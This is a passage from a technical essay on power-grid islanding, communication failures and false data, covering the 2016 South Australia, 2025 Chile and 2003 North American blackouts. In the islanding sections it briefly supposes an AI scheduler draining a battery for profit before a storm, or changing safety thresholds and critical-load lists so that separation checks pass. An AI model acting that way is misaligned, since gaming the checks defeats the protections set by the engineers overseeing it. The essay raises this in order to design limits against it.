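The breaker's settings explain the blackouts. It opened within 0.32 seconds if the voltage fell below 45% of nominal, but it could stay closed for five seconds if the voltage was between 45% and 70%. The solar and battery inverters lost synchronism within a few cycles of a severe disturbance. With the breaker still closed, the diesels then became unstable and tripped too, leaving nothing to form an island.

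This is good evidence that complying with the standard can black out a site, but not of how often this happens. The inverters were grid-following and used an older method of synchronisation, so a grid-forming battery might have kept running. A sudden loss of a third of a grid's spinning generation is also extreme. Three of the six authors work for Eaton, which sells microgrid equipment.

Opening early can also harm the grid. In the fault case the site was exporting 2.4 MW, which the grid would have lost just as it was recovering. IEEE 1547 waives the voltage ride-through requirement for a site that keeps its exports below a tenth of its generating capacity and takes its own load with it when it separates, since the grid loses little when such a site leaves. Manson and colleagues describe controllers that hold the exchange with the grid at zero when separation is likely, for instance during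 extreme weather. A designed island needs this balance between generation and load, though the same balance makes an accidental island hard to detect. An AI dispatcher with a good storm forecast could establish it hours ahead.

### What an island needs in order to run

Clause 8.2 of IEEE 1547-2018 covers intentional islands and groups DERs by what they can do in an island. A DER with no category should normally stop. An "intentional island-capable" DER can switch off or modify its island detection. A "black start-capable" DER can also energise a dead network, and an "isochronous-capable" DER can regulate voltage and frequency.

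Every intentional island needs a switch that separates it from the grid and stays open until reconnection is safe. The switch protects crews on the utility's side, so the sources behind it can keep running. The switch's position also determines when island detection may be turned off. If a battery's software wrongly registers the switch as open and turns off detection, the battery could energise the street outside. The software should read the switch's position directly and not rely on a message from the cloud.

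At least one source in the island must set the voltage and frequency. This can be a grid-forming inverter or a synchronous generator, but it has to be running when the section separates or able to take over almost at once. A standby diesel may need ten seconds to start, so a site that depends on one will lose power until it starts unless a battery supplies the load in the meantime. If several sources supply the island, one typically holds the frequency constant while the rest follow it or share load by droop.

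Supply and load must balance at separation, or be brought into balance very quickly, because small islands have little inertia. Suppose a site like the simulated one has 1.5 MVA of diesels with H = 3 seconds and is importing 600 kW when the switch opens. The frequency formula from the opening section gives an initial fall of 60 × 0.6 / (2 × 3 × 1.5) = 4 Hz per second. A load-shedding scheme that waits for a low frequency may act too late, so Manson and colleagues describe schemes that act when a breaker carrying current opens. The controller keeps track of how much power would be missing if each breaker opened, and which loads to drop. It also needs a record of which loads are critical, so that it drops 600 kW of air conditioning rather than an operating theatre.

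The island then needs enough energy to keep running. A battery with 800 kWh available can carry 400 kW for two hours, after which the site needs fuel, sunshine or less load. Even without a malfunction, an AI scheduler whose objective is to earn money may sell the battery's energy during the evening peak and leave it empty just before a storm. The practical remedy is to set a minimum charge level in the battery's own controller that the scheduler cannot lower.

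Protection has to work with small fault currents. A relay set to open at three times normal current will not act if the only sources are inverters limited to 1.5 times normal. Designers can switch the relays to other settings when the island forms, use relays that compare the current entering and leaving a section, or keep a rotating machine online to supply fault current. Otherwise, a damaged cable may stay live.

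An island can lose its earthing when it disconnects from the grid, because on many networks the neutral conductor is linked to earth at the utility's transformer, on the far side of the switch. The island can keep running without this link, but if one phase then touches the earth, too little current may flow to trip a relay, and the other two phases can rise to 1.73 times their normal voltage to earth. The island therefore needs its own earthing transformer or a neutral link that closes when the switch opens.

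### Dispatch and transition

A microgrid controller coordinates these parts. IEEE 2030.7, published in 2017, defines two core functions for such controllers. The dispatch function sets how much each generator and battery should produce and which flexible loads should run, whether the microgrid is connected or islanded. It typically repeats this calculation every few minutes. The transition function handles planned and unplanned separation, reconnection and restart after a blackout. It operates the switch, changes the operating mode of the sources and sheds load where necessary.

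In a planned separation, the dispatch function first brings the power flow through the switch close to zero. The grid-forming source then takes over, and the switch opens. If the battery is low or a generator fails to start, the controller can cancel the separation. An unplanned separation begins with a fault or an open breaker, and the imbalance equals the power that was flowing through the switch at that moment. The transition function has only a fraction of a second to respond, so it must use a stored plan.

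AI is therefore better suited to dispatch, and the layered design that Manson and colleagues recommend supports this division. Protective relays in the bottom layer handle island detection and separation, the middle layer centrally controls loads and sources, and the top layer handles forecasting and economic optimisation. If equipment in a higher layer fails, the layers below keep working.

This independence protects the site if the top layer stops, but gives less protection if the top layer keeps running and makes poor decisions. An optimiser that schedules heavy imports and an empty battery has left the site unable to run alone before the relays even act. The transition function must therefore check continuously whether the site could run alone, and the dispatch function needs limits that keep it able to do so.

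Both standards were under revision in 2026. IEEE (2026) lists the 2018 text of IEEE 1547 as expiring in 2028. Work on its replacement began in March 2022 and is authorised until 31 December 2026, according to IEEE's *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)* (2026), a list current to April. IEEE 1547.4, the guide to designing intentional islands, dates from 2011, and its revision has until the end of 2027.

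IEEE 2030.7 will become inactive in December 2027 unless the revision authorised in March 2025 replaces it. NRECA's *IEEE 2030.7-Rev Update* (2026), an advisory from the association of American electric cooperatives, describes a new annex on data centres, some of which now approach or exceed 500 MW. A microgrid of that size is comparable to a power station, so islanding it would affect a whole region.

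### South Australia, 28 September 2016

An island can fail even when it has generators, a point of separation and a load-shedding scheme, as happened in South Australia. The state is at the western end of eastern Australia's grid, and its main link to the rest is the Heywood interconnector to Victoria. On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines at places about 170 km apart. The resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes.

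The wind farms rode through the first voltage dips, but then nine of them cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), traced eight of these reductions to a protection setting in the turbines' software. Although the turbines could handle each dip, the software reduced their power when the number of dips within two minutes reached a preset limit.

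Power from Victoria surged to replace the lost wind generation. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm reduced its output, a special protection scheme disconnected the overloaded interconnector. South Australia was now an island, about 1,000 MW short of the 1,826 MW its customers were using. The whole state blacked out, cutting supply to some 850,000 customers. According to AEMO's analysis, the collapse was inevitable once the state had separated.

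Load shedding was meant to prevent this, but the frequency fell too fast, by most accounts at roughly 6 Hz per second. At that rate, it drops from 50 Hz to 49 Hz, where load shedding begins, in 0.17 seconds. A relay then needs several cycles to confirm the reading, and the breaker needs several more to open. If that takes a quarter of a second, the first customers disconnect when the frequency is near 47.5 Hz. Half a second after leaving 50 Hz, the frequency reaches 47 Hz, where power stations no longer have to stay connected. Relays set to act below 49 Hz would have disconnected their customers too late to help.

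More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency and left more time to respond. To limit the initial fall in frequency to 3 Hz per second with 1,000 MW missing, the spinning machines would have needed to store 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 3), or about 8,300 megawatt-seconds. With H = 4 seconds, that means nearly 2,100 MVA of machines, which is more than the state's demand that afternoon. Inertia alone was therefore an unrealistic remedy. The state needed a smaller deficit, which meant importing less beforehand or shedding load sooner.

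In response, AEMO limited the flow on the interconnector so that losing the link alone would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second, and required a minimum number of synchronous generators to run. If those machines stored 4,000 megawatt-seconds, for example, the limit would allow imports of 3 × 2 × 4,000 / 50 = 480 MW. AEMO also recommended studying a scheme that would shed load as soon as the flow on the interconnector jumped, before the link disconnected. Such a scheme would have had about 0.7 seconds to work in 2016. It would also need fast voltage control, because AEMO warned that shedding a lot of load could cause severe overvoltages, a problem that later occurred in Spain.

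The unknown setting is the more troubling part for anyone designing an automatic controller. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) called it "a previously unknown technical setting", and AEMO concluded that grid security depends on correct technical information about connected equipment. AEMO's modelling indicates that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not reduced their output. Yet AGL, which ran several of the wind farms, said they had performed in accordance with their design, the performance standards and their licences. AEMO's first recommendation was to change the licence conditions, which suggests that the rules had not dealt adequately with repeated dips.

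AEMO found that the variability of the wind had no material effect on the blackout. Its head said that coal and gas generators had also failed to ride through voltage dips in earlier disturbances because of "complex software control systems" (quoted by the state's treasurer in Parliament of South Australia, 2017). The 2016 setting was an explicit number, so owners could find and change it within weeks. A trained controller might reduce output after repeated dips without any such number for an inspector to find.

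Once the interconnector opened, even a better controller probably could not have saved the island. Before that, a controller that accounted for the dip limit could have reduced imports as the storm approached, although this would have meant running more expensive local generation for an event that might never happen. Forming an island under stress remains difficult elsewhere too. In Chile's blackout of February 2025, the grid split into islands that also collapsed.

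### When a controller may choose to island

A controller should be allowed to run a section of the grid as an island only if engineers have built the section for that purpose and tested its switch, source, protection and earthing. On an ordinary street, neither a battery nor the AI that schedules it should be able to form an island. If the grid supply fails, the battery must stop feeding the street within the time limit, whatever the schedule requires.

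Even in an engineered island, permission should depend on conditions at that moment, since a site that could separate safely at noon may be unable to do so at seven in the evening. Before a planned separation, the controller can check three quantities. The frequency must not fall faster than load shedding can handle:

f0·ΔP / (2·H·S) ≤ R_max

Here ΔP is the power that would be missing after the switch opens, H·S is the energy in the island's spinning machines, and R_max is the fastest fall in frequency that tests have shown the island can survive. For an island run entirely by inverters, the designer must replace this condition with a tested limit on sudden load changes. Next, spare generation, battery power and sheddable load must together be at least ΔP. Finally, the stored energy and fuel must cover the critical load for the promised run time.

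If a check fails, the controller should stay connected and reduce the imbalance, for example by lowering demand or starting a generator. A fault may still force a separation before the controller has finished, so the relays need a stored plan for that case. They should shed load immediately if the island can be saved, and otherwise shut it down in an order that leaves the equipment undamaged and ready to restart. An AI dispatcher can make a successful separation more likely by keeping the battery charged and imports low. It should not be allowed to change R_max, the minimum charge or the list of critical loads to pass the checks.

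## Loss of communication

Many DERs receive their schedules over household internet or mobile networks, which fail more often than the grid does. A device's last instruction becomes less reliable the longer its link is down, though losing the link is not an emergency in itself.

### Four ways a link can fail

A dead link is easy to detect because messages stop in both directions. A slow link delivers messages late or out of order. If an aggregator sends a battery a command to discharge and a minute later sends a command to stop, the two may arrive in reverse order, and the battery will keep discharging.

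A communication link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. If commands reach a battery but its readings do not get back, nothing at the battery indicates a fault, while the scheduler plans without current data on how much energy is left. If readings get through but commands do not, the scheduler has fresh data from a battery it cannot control.

A link that repeats old values is the hardest failure to notice, because messages keep arriving on time and in the right format. This can happen when a gateway, a box that collects readings from several devices, loses contact with a battery and keeps forwarding the last reading it stored. An AI dispatcher could then plan for hours around a battery that appears to be 80% full but is empty. A neural network would process the reading as usual, because 80% is an ordinary charge level.

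### Heartbeats, timestamps and timeouts

Each end of a link sends heartbeats, which are short messages at fixed intervals. If none arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the receiver treats the link as lost. A short timeout causes false alarms because networks occasionally drop messages, and a long one delays the response to a real failure.

Suppose a battery should receive a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the battery declares the link lost after n missing heartbeats in a row, the number of false alarms per day is about

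8,640 × 0.01ⁿ

With n = 1, the battery raises 86 false alarms a day. With n = 2, it raises about one a day. With n = 3, it raises about one every four months but needs 20 to 30 seconds to detect a real failure. In a fleet of 100,000 batteries, even n = 3 produces about 860 false alarms a day.

The formula is too optimistic for most homes because real losses come in bursts. A restarting router may be offline for two minutes, long enough to lose 12 heartbeats in a row, so timeouts for home devices have to last minutes. Relays at the two ends of a high-voltage line need to detect a failed channel within a fraction of a second, so they use dedicated links and exchange data continuously.

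When a link fails in only one direction, the end that still receives simple heartbeats cannot detect the failure from them. It can if each heartbeat includes the number of the latest message received from the other end. For example, if a battery has sent message 500 but the aggregator's heartbeats still acknowledge message 430, the battery can detect that its readings are not getting through.

Timestamps let a receiver detect slow links and old values. It compares the time in each message with its own clock and rejects anything too old. The device that makes the measurement has to add the timestamp, because a gateway that stamps messages as it forwards them would make an old reading look new. The clocks also have to agree. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by 1.7 seconds after a day, which hardly matters for a charging schedule, but after a year without correction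 the error is about ten minutes, which is large enough to affect the schedule.

### What a device can do when messages stop

Once a device has declared its link lost, it has four basic options.

| Response | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last instruction | Short gaps | Conditions change and the instruction becomes wrong |
| Ramp to a default setting | Long outages | A cautious default wastes capacity, and a generous one may overload the network |
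| Follow local frequency and voltage | Devices with spare power and energy | The device cannot detect an overload elsewhere |
| Disconnect | Links whose signal is itself a permission to run | The grid loses power or voltage support that it may need |

Holding the last instruction is usually best at first, because most gaps end before much has changed. Holding the last value is riskier for measurements than for commands. For example, a solar plant might be allowed to export up to 10 MW, with a controller that raises output whenever the measured export is below that limit. If the measurement freezes at 9.8 MW, the reading doesn't change as output rises, so the controller keeps raising output until the plant reaches its maximum.

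A default setting is a limit or set-point stored in the device for use when no valid instruction is available. Moving to it over a few minutes avoids a sudden change in power. Local control can support the grid whether the device is holding its last instruction or using a default. However, it may miss a transformer overheating two streets away, because the frequency and voltage at a battery's terminals can still be normal.

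Disconnecting is appropriate when a controller loses the permissive signal that guards against unintentional islands. A battery that loses only its schedule can do better by holding its last instruction for several minutes and then ramping to a default, with its local response active throughout.

### Default settings in existing rules

IEEE 2030.5, a standard for messages between utilities and customers' devices, includes much of this sequence in its data format. A "DERControl" is an event with a start time and a duration, such as a limit on output from 12:00 to 12:30. A "DefaultDERControl" applies whenever no event is active. The device downloads both in advance, so it can follow them without a connection. California's profile of the standard requires a device that loses contact to complete any scheduled event and then return to its default settings.

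An instruction that expires unless the utility renews it has an advantage over a timeout because the device does not need to work out whether the link is dead, slow or one-way. The device does need an accurate clock, and it needs a default setting from the installer in case it has never connected.

CSIP-AUS, the Australian profile, adds limits on how much power a site may import or export. In South Australia, a house with a flexible connection can typically export up to 10 kW per phase when the network has room. If the house loses contact with the utility, its limit falls to 1.5 kW. The local network can accept that much from each house under most conditions, so the house mainly needs the link to export more. If houses could export freely until the utility told them to stop, the utility couldn't reduce their exports when the link broke.

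The cost is wasted solar power. A house exporting 8 kW has to give up 6.5 kW because of a faulty router, even if the network has plenty of room, and many houses falling back together would remove a lot of generation at once. The limit also applies to the whole house, so the inverter needs a working link to the meter at the connection point. If that link fails too, the inverter can be sure of complying only by capping its own output at 1.5 kW. (Vehicle chargers need a different kind of default, since the driver still expects a charged car in the morning.)

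Larger plants have several communication links that can fail separately. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors*, written for its power plant controller, lists links to the grid operator, the company that markets the plant's power, the generating units and the meters at the connection point. When a link fails, the controller can apply a preset value ("Default") or keep the last valid one ("Last"), depending on which setting engineers choose. They can also set a delay before normal operation restarts. Beckhoff ties the function to requirements in German VDE and European EN standards.

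The controller saves the fallback value and restores it after a restart, even if communication has not returned. This prevents a plant from starting up with no limit, but with "Last" the restored value could be days old. "Last" is therefore safest with an expiry time, after which the plant switches to a default.

### How long a held instruction stays safe

An engineer can calculate the expiry time from whichever resource runs out first. For a battery discharging into a local feeder,

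T = min(E/P, M/r)

Here E is the energy the battery holds above its reserve, and P is the battery's discharge power. The feeder's margin, M, is the extra power it can export before it reaches a limit, and r is the rate at which other changes use up that margin.

A battery with 400 kWh above its reserve can discharge at 500 kW for 48 minutes. If the feeder has 300 kW of margin and its solar output is rising by 20 kW a minute, the margin runs out after 15 minutes, so the instruction expires then, although the battery still has most of its usable energy.

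The 15 minutes should be counted from when the measurements behind the instruction were taken. If the battery takes five minutes to declare the link lost, it has only ten left. The value of r should be the fastest plausible rise, not the average. When clouds move away, solar output on the feeder might rise by 100 kW a minute, which would use up the margin in three minutes, so a five-minute timeout would be too long.

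When the battery stops discharging, it frees 500 kW of capacity on the feeder, but solar output rising by 20 kW a minute would use that up in another 25 minutes. By then the solar inverters must be limiting their own output, for example through a fallback export limit.

An AI scheduler could improve on a fixed expiry time by setting a separate one for each instruction, based on its forecasts of sunshine and demand. It might set an hour on a calm winter evening, but only two minutes on a day of broken cloud. Since a poor forecast could make the expiry time dangerously long, the battery's controller should enforce a maximum that the scheduler cannot extend.

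### Planning around devices that cannot be reached

A battery that loses contact with the central controller is still charging or discharging, so the controller should keep accounting for it in its plans. *Fallback Strategies in Operation Control of Microgrids with Communication Failures* (Löser, Sampathirao and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in a simulated island with two batteries, two fuel-burning generators, a wind turbine and solar panels. The central controller used model predictive control. Every 30 minutes it calculated the cheapest schedule for about the next six hours and carried out only the first step.

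A battery that lost its link followed the last schedule it had received, and held the final value once the schedule ran out. Its local controller still responded to frequency, so its output was

p = d + χ·ρ

where d is the power in the stored schedule, χ is the strength of the local response, and ρ is a quantity proportional to the frequency deviation. The central controller cannot change d or χ, but it can change ρ by giving the units it can still reach set-points that do not quite match the load.

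Suppose the stored schedule has the battery discharging at 0.1 units of power, the best plan has it charging at 0.3, and χ = 1. This requires ρ = −0.4, so the central controller schedules a surplus from the other units. The surplus raises the frequency, and the battery's local response absorbs it. A second battery, still in contact and with χ = 0.5, would also respond, by −0.2, so the central controller raises its set-point by 0.2 to cancel the effect. The central controller cannot read the first battery's charge but can estimate it from the stored schedule and the battery's share of the island's forecast errors.

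Löser and colleagues proved that when a single battery is out of reach, the best plan for given forecasts is as good as with every link working. They simulated a day with a six-hour communication failure starting at 10:00, when wind and solar output was high. A controller that ignored the local response wasted 18% more renewable energy than normal with one battery out of reach, and 44% more with both. Using the local response reduced the extra waste to zero with one battery out of reach and about 2% with both.

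The method assumes that both ends detect the failure, but a link that still worked in one direction could prevent this. The battery might then hold its last set-point while the central controller treated it as following the stored schedule, and the controller's estimate of the battery's charge would drift. The optimisation also had no separate limit on frequency deviation. Löser and colleagues note that designers could add one, and they would need to because solar inverters and load-shedding relays also respond to frequency. The method works only when the microgrid is islanded, since a single microgrid is far too small to shift the main grid's frequency.

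A different approach does without the central controller. In distributed-averaging control, each inverter corrects the frequency error that droop leaves behind and compares its correction, Ω, with those of its neighbours:

k·dΩᵢ/dt = −Δωᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼ·(Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ)

Δωᵢ is the frequency error at inverter i, k sets the speed of the correction, and aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link to neighbour j. The first term on the right restores the frequency, and the sum keeps the corrections similar so that the inverters share the load fairly. When a link fails, its weight aᵢⱼ becomes zero. The inverter can still correct the frequency, but its share of the load may drift.

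*A Connectively Stable and Robust Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control Scheme* (Al-Karsani, Khanbaghi and Zečević, 2025) describes a controller that gives communication links less weight and adds local feedback, so that the network should stay stable whichever links fail. The researchers tested it on three simulated microgrids with five battery inverters. In one test, they shut down the communication links and separated one microgrid two seconds later. The average voltage error was 0.15%, compared with 0.73% for the basic method. Frequency control also improved, but this has little practical importance because even the basic method kept the average peak frequency error below 0.002 Hz.

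The errors were much larger when part of the network separated physically but the communication links stayed up, because inverters kept comparing their values with those of neighbours they were no longer wired to. The basic method's average voltage error then reached 3.8%, about five times as high as with the links down. The two tests are not directly comparable, because they separated different parts of the network and the researchers also altered the link weights to imitate false data. Still, it is plausible that misleading data does more harm than a loss of communication.

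The new scheme shares power more slowly than the basic one, which Al-Karsani and colleagues warn can drain the batteries unevenly. Their simulations cover only seconds, so they do not show how far the batteries' charge levels would diverge during an outage of several hours.

### The satellite outage of 2022

The largest practical test of lost communication came on 24 February 2022, when a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of about 11 GW. The turbines kept generating because each had its own controller that could adjust its blades and shut it down if something went wrong. Many modems needed replacing on site, so some turbines stayed out of contact for weeks.

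If Enercon had programmed the turbines to stop on losing the link, the grid would have lost 3.3 GW at 30% output, even though nothing was wrong with the turbines. Continuing on local control was clearly the better default, but it carried risk because Enercon could not receive early signs of a worn bearing or reset a turbine that had stopped. A grid operator that relied on the same satellite link also could not have ordered the turbines to reduce output to relieve an overloaded line.

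### Chile, 25 February 2025

Three years later, an attempt to restore a failed communication link blacked out almost all of Chile. The link served the protection system of a double-circuit 500 kV line owned by Interchile. The line was carrying about 1,800 MW to the centre and south from the north, where solar and wind plants were producing most of the output.

Differential relays protected the line by comparing the current entering at one end with the current leaving at the other. A difference suggests that current is escaping through a fault, so the relays open the breakers. The relays at the two ends need a communication channel to exchange measurements, which they must align in time.

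Each circuit had two such protection systems. According to *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the grid operator's official fault study, the main communications module had failed, which left the differential function of the first system inactive. The second system was working over a backup channel. Interchile had reported the failure at 13:35 and described the backup as fully operational, according to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025). The line kept running for another hour and 40 minutes. At 15:15:41, while staff on site were trying to recover the main channel, the first system's relays resynchronised and, in doing so, tripped both circuits, although the line had no fault.

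Losing the link had not interrupted the flow of power, but restoring it did. Resynchronisation is a delicate moment for differential relays because a timing error can look like a fault. If the relays misalign their measurements by a time δt, a healthy line carrying current I appears to have a difference of

2·I·sin(π·f·δt)

At 50 Hz, a timing error of 5 milliseconds produces a false difference of 1.4 times the line current. This is a general hazard, and it may not be what happened in Chile. Interchile told the operator in March 2025 that it was still investigating why its relays had acted.

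The second protection system could not prevent the trip, because it was there to open the breakers if the first system failed to, and either could open them alone. Engineers can reduce the risk by blocking a relay's trip signal until its readings have agreed with those of the healthy system for some time, or by working on one circuit at a time. The operator had planned for the loss of any single element, but not for the loss of both circuits together. It could have reduced the flow beforehand if it had known about the work, but it told the regulator that Interchile had given no notice and had no work permit. Similarly, a battery that regains contact with its scheduler should discard any commands that expired during the outage and check several fresh ones before leaving its default.

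With both circuits open, power shifted to a weaker 220 kV route, which began to oscillate and tripped as well. The grid split 1.6 seconds after the first trip, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation by the grid operator's manager of electrical studies (Velar, 2025). About 30% of the system was in the northern island and 70% in the central-southern one.

The southern island had been importing about 2,100 MW. Load shedding briefly steadied its frequency at 48.5 Hz, but it then fell to 47.5 Hz, the level at which Chilean rules allow generators to disconnect. More generators tripped, and the island collapsed about four seconds after the split. About 1,450 MW of generation had disconnected earlier than it should have, which increased the initial shortfall by roughly two thirds.

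Load shedding also worked poorly because it disconnected small solar plants along with customers. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chile had more than 2.2 GW of solar generation on its local networks at the time. When a relay cuts off a feeder with 10 MW of demand and 8 MW of solar output, the rest of the grid gains only 2 MW.

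The northern island had surplus generation and lasted about four minutes. Velar attributes its collapse to low frequency, but the official fault study attributes it to high voltages that disconnected generators and customers in succession. Both accounts could be right if the high voltages disconnected so much generation that the surplus became a shortage.

Velar's simulations indicate that the southern island would have remained stable if all its protection had worked correctly. Velar and colleagues, who calibrated their model against recordings from the event, concluded that equipment meeting the existing requirements could probably have prevented a total collapse. In August 2025, Peña reported in the newspaper Diario Financiero that a university team led by Claudia Rahmann had found that both islands could have survived if generators had stayed connected, load shedding had disconnected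 only demand, and northern renewable plants had reduced their output as the frequency rose.

These findings are not fully independent, because Velar works for the grid operator, which also commissioned the university study. The regulator had brought charges against the operator's board and eight companies. The university team still criticised poor coordination between the operator and the regulator, and called it "unjustifiable" that an automatic scheme for splitting the grid into two islands, designed in 2020, was not in place in 2025. By October 2026 there was a plan of 20 measures to contain disturbances, according to Cooperativa's *Coordinador eléctrico* (2026). Peña's *A casi dos años del apagón del 25F, aún no se zanja* (2026) reported that responsibility for paying compensation was still unsettled that November.

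The simulations show that the islands could have survived if every plant and protection scheme had worked correctly, but a fallback that depends on so many owners' settings is fragile. The operator has since told owners to correct the settings that caused unexpected trips and asked them for load-shedding data it had lacked.

Further communication failures slowed the recovery. The transmission company Transelec lost its SCADA system, which displays the state of the network and lets staff operate switches remotely, and did not restore it until 17:39. At 18:55, the operator still had no data on three breakers at the Charrúa substation during an attempt to energise the substation from a hydroelectric unit. The unit tripped on low frequency. *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* presumes that at least one of the breakers was closed, although the recovery plan required them to be open.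 It took nine hours to restore 90% of regulated demand.

The operator then ordered Transelec to have staff take over 13 substations on site within 30 minutes whenever its SCADA system is unavailable. These staff would arrive too late to save an island that collapses in four seconds, but they could check a breaker's position before anyone tries to energise the substation.

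## Loss of trust in commands, data or the controller itself

A device can detect a silent link with a timeout. Loss of trust is harder to detect because messages still arrive even when the sender, the content or the controller should be doubted. A valid digital signature proves that the sender held the right key and that nobody altered the message on the way, but the key may be stolen or the content wrong. For example, an aggregator with a bug in its scheduling software will still validly sign every bad command.

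Waiting does not help a controller much in detecting false readings. A link that has been silent for ten minutes is almost certainly down, but false readings can still look just like true ones after that long.

### False or harmful commands

A command can be harmful because an impostor sent it, a genuine operator made a mistake, or an AI scheduler pursued the wrong objective. The battery receiving it needs protection in all three cases, so the most useful checks examine the command itself as well as the sender.

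The simplest check is a fixed limit. A home battery with a 5 kW limit never delivers 8 kW, whoever sends the command. But fixed limits don't stop commands that do harm only in combination. If 200,000 batteries are charging at 5 kW and all receive an order to discharge at 5 kW, each one stays within its limit, but together they add 2 GW to the grid. On the 10 GW grid with H = 4 seconds from the earlier examples, the frequency would start to rise at 1.25 Hz per second.

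Limiting how fast remote commands can change each battery's power reduces this danger. With a limit of 1 kW a minute, the reversal takes ten minutes and the fleet shifts by 200 MW a minute. With 5% droop, the generators in the example absorb each 200 MW step with a frequency change of 0.05 Hz, and dispatchers have time to react. The limit must not apply to the battery's own response to frequency, which has to act within a second. However, the limit slows genuine emergency orders.

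A battery can also compare a command with local conditions. An order to discharge at full power is suspicious when the frequency is already 50.3 Hz, because the grid has a surplus of power. The order may still be genuine if it is meant to relieve an overloaded line that the battery cannot measure. For large changes, the battery could require confirmation from a second source, such as the grid operator as well as the aggregator. This check fails if both sources rely on the same bad forecast, and it blocks genuine orders when the link to the second source is down.

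A more precise local limit comes from Abdirash and Cui (2025), in *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees*. They designed it for direct-current microgrids, partly in response to false set-points. Let h be the margin between the present state and a safety limit, for example the number of volts left before the voltage is too high. Their safety condition amounts to

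dh/dt ≥ −β·h³

where β is a positive constant. If the margin halves, the fastest permitted approach to the limit falls to an eighth, so the voltage can come close to the limit but not cross it. Each converter applies the rule without communication. The rule does not identify a false set-point, but it bounds the damage one can do. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the circuit and true local measurements, and Abdirash and Cui tested the controller only in simulation.

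### False or stale measurements

A controller can obey every limit and still do harm if its measurements are wrong. One check is whether the readings are physically consistent with each other. If a meter shows 300 kW entering a junction and the meters on the two outgoing cables show 200 kW and 50 kW, at least one of the three meters is wrong. The check does not identify which one, and it accepts any set of false readings that add up. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (Ogiesoba-Eguakun and Rath, 2026) notes that consistency checks can handle sudden or large disturbances but struggle with coordinated or covert ones.

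They instead trained a detector using a simulated microgrid with ten inverters, where they interfered with the signals that the inverters use to coordinate, for example by adding a slow drift or freezing a value. The detector distinguished attacks from normal operation with 94.8% accuracy, which is useful for alerting staff but too unreliable for disconnecting equipment automatically. If a detector that checks once a minute wrongly flags 1% of healthy minutes, it raises about 14 false alarms a day. With one real attack a year, that is more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one. The training data also came from one-second simulations, so a falsification that develops over an hour could look quite different.

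An independent local measurement is often better evidence. If a gateway keeps reporting that a large battery is discharging at 500 kW, a meter at the substation can show whether that power is reaching the feeder. The dispatcher can also order a small change, say 50 kW, and check whether the substation meter responds. A gateway that repeats old values would not produce that change at the substation. This method fails for a single home battery, because 5 kW is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the feeder's load.

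When several sensors measure the same quantity, a controller can use the middle value. Three sensors tolerate one false reading, and in general 2f + 1 sensors tolerate f. This holds only if the sensors fail independently, so three readings that pass through the same gateway should count as one.

A controller can sometimes detect frozen values because real measurements of power and voltage fluctuate. A reading that stays the same to the last digit for several minutes is suspect. This test doesn't work for a breaker's position, which may not change for months.

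### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its alarms without anyone there noticing.

The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, but it no longer alerted FirstEnergy's operators to changes. It had no alarm for alarm software failure, so the operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

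At 14:41, the main server running the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. The servers paged the company's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. When the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, their diagnostics showed every process running, although the alarms were still frozen.

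From 15:05, high-voltage lines began to trip after touching overgrown trees. Other organisations and FirstEnergy's own field staff called to report problems, but the operators discounted what they heard because it conflicted with their outdated information. By 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody did so, and an uncontrollable cascade began at 16:06.

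NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, and warns against blaming the alarm processor or the trees. The warning is fair, since FirstEnergy had no procedure that would have revealed the alarm processor's failure. One remedy is to feed a harmless test event into the alarm system every minute and check that it appears on the operators' screens. The AI filter in Shenzhen, which removes most alarm signals before dispatchers see them, needs this kind of test because dispatchers see few alarms even when it is working. A backup should also start from a clean state, or it may reproduce the fault that made it necessary.

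A plausibility check can fail even when the measurements are correct, as happened the same afternoon. MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability in the region, used a state estimator, software that fits measurements to a model of the network. At about 12:15, the mismatch between the measurements and the model became too large because the model showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst corrected this but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on. A second line, which had tripped at 14:02, caused the same problem, and an operator mistakenly told the engineer that it was in service. The estimator and the tools that depended on it returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. An AI controller that treated every such mismatch as a sign of bad sensors would have discarded correct readings and kept using the faulty model.

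### A learned controller outside its training

A learned controller can also fail when its commands are genuine and its data are accurate. A neural network produces an output for any input, including conditions absent from its training data. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, warns that it can then act confidently but unsafely, for example by regulating voltage poorly. Such unfamiliar conditions could arise from new patterns of vehicle charging, storm damage to solar panels or a surge in air conditioning during a heatwave.

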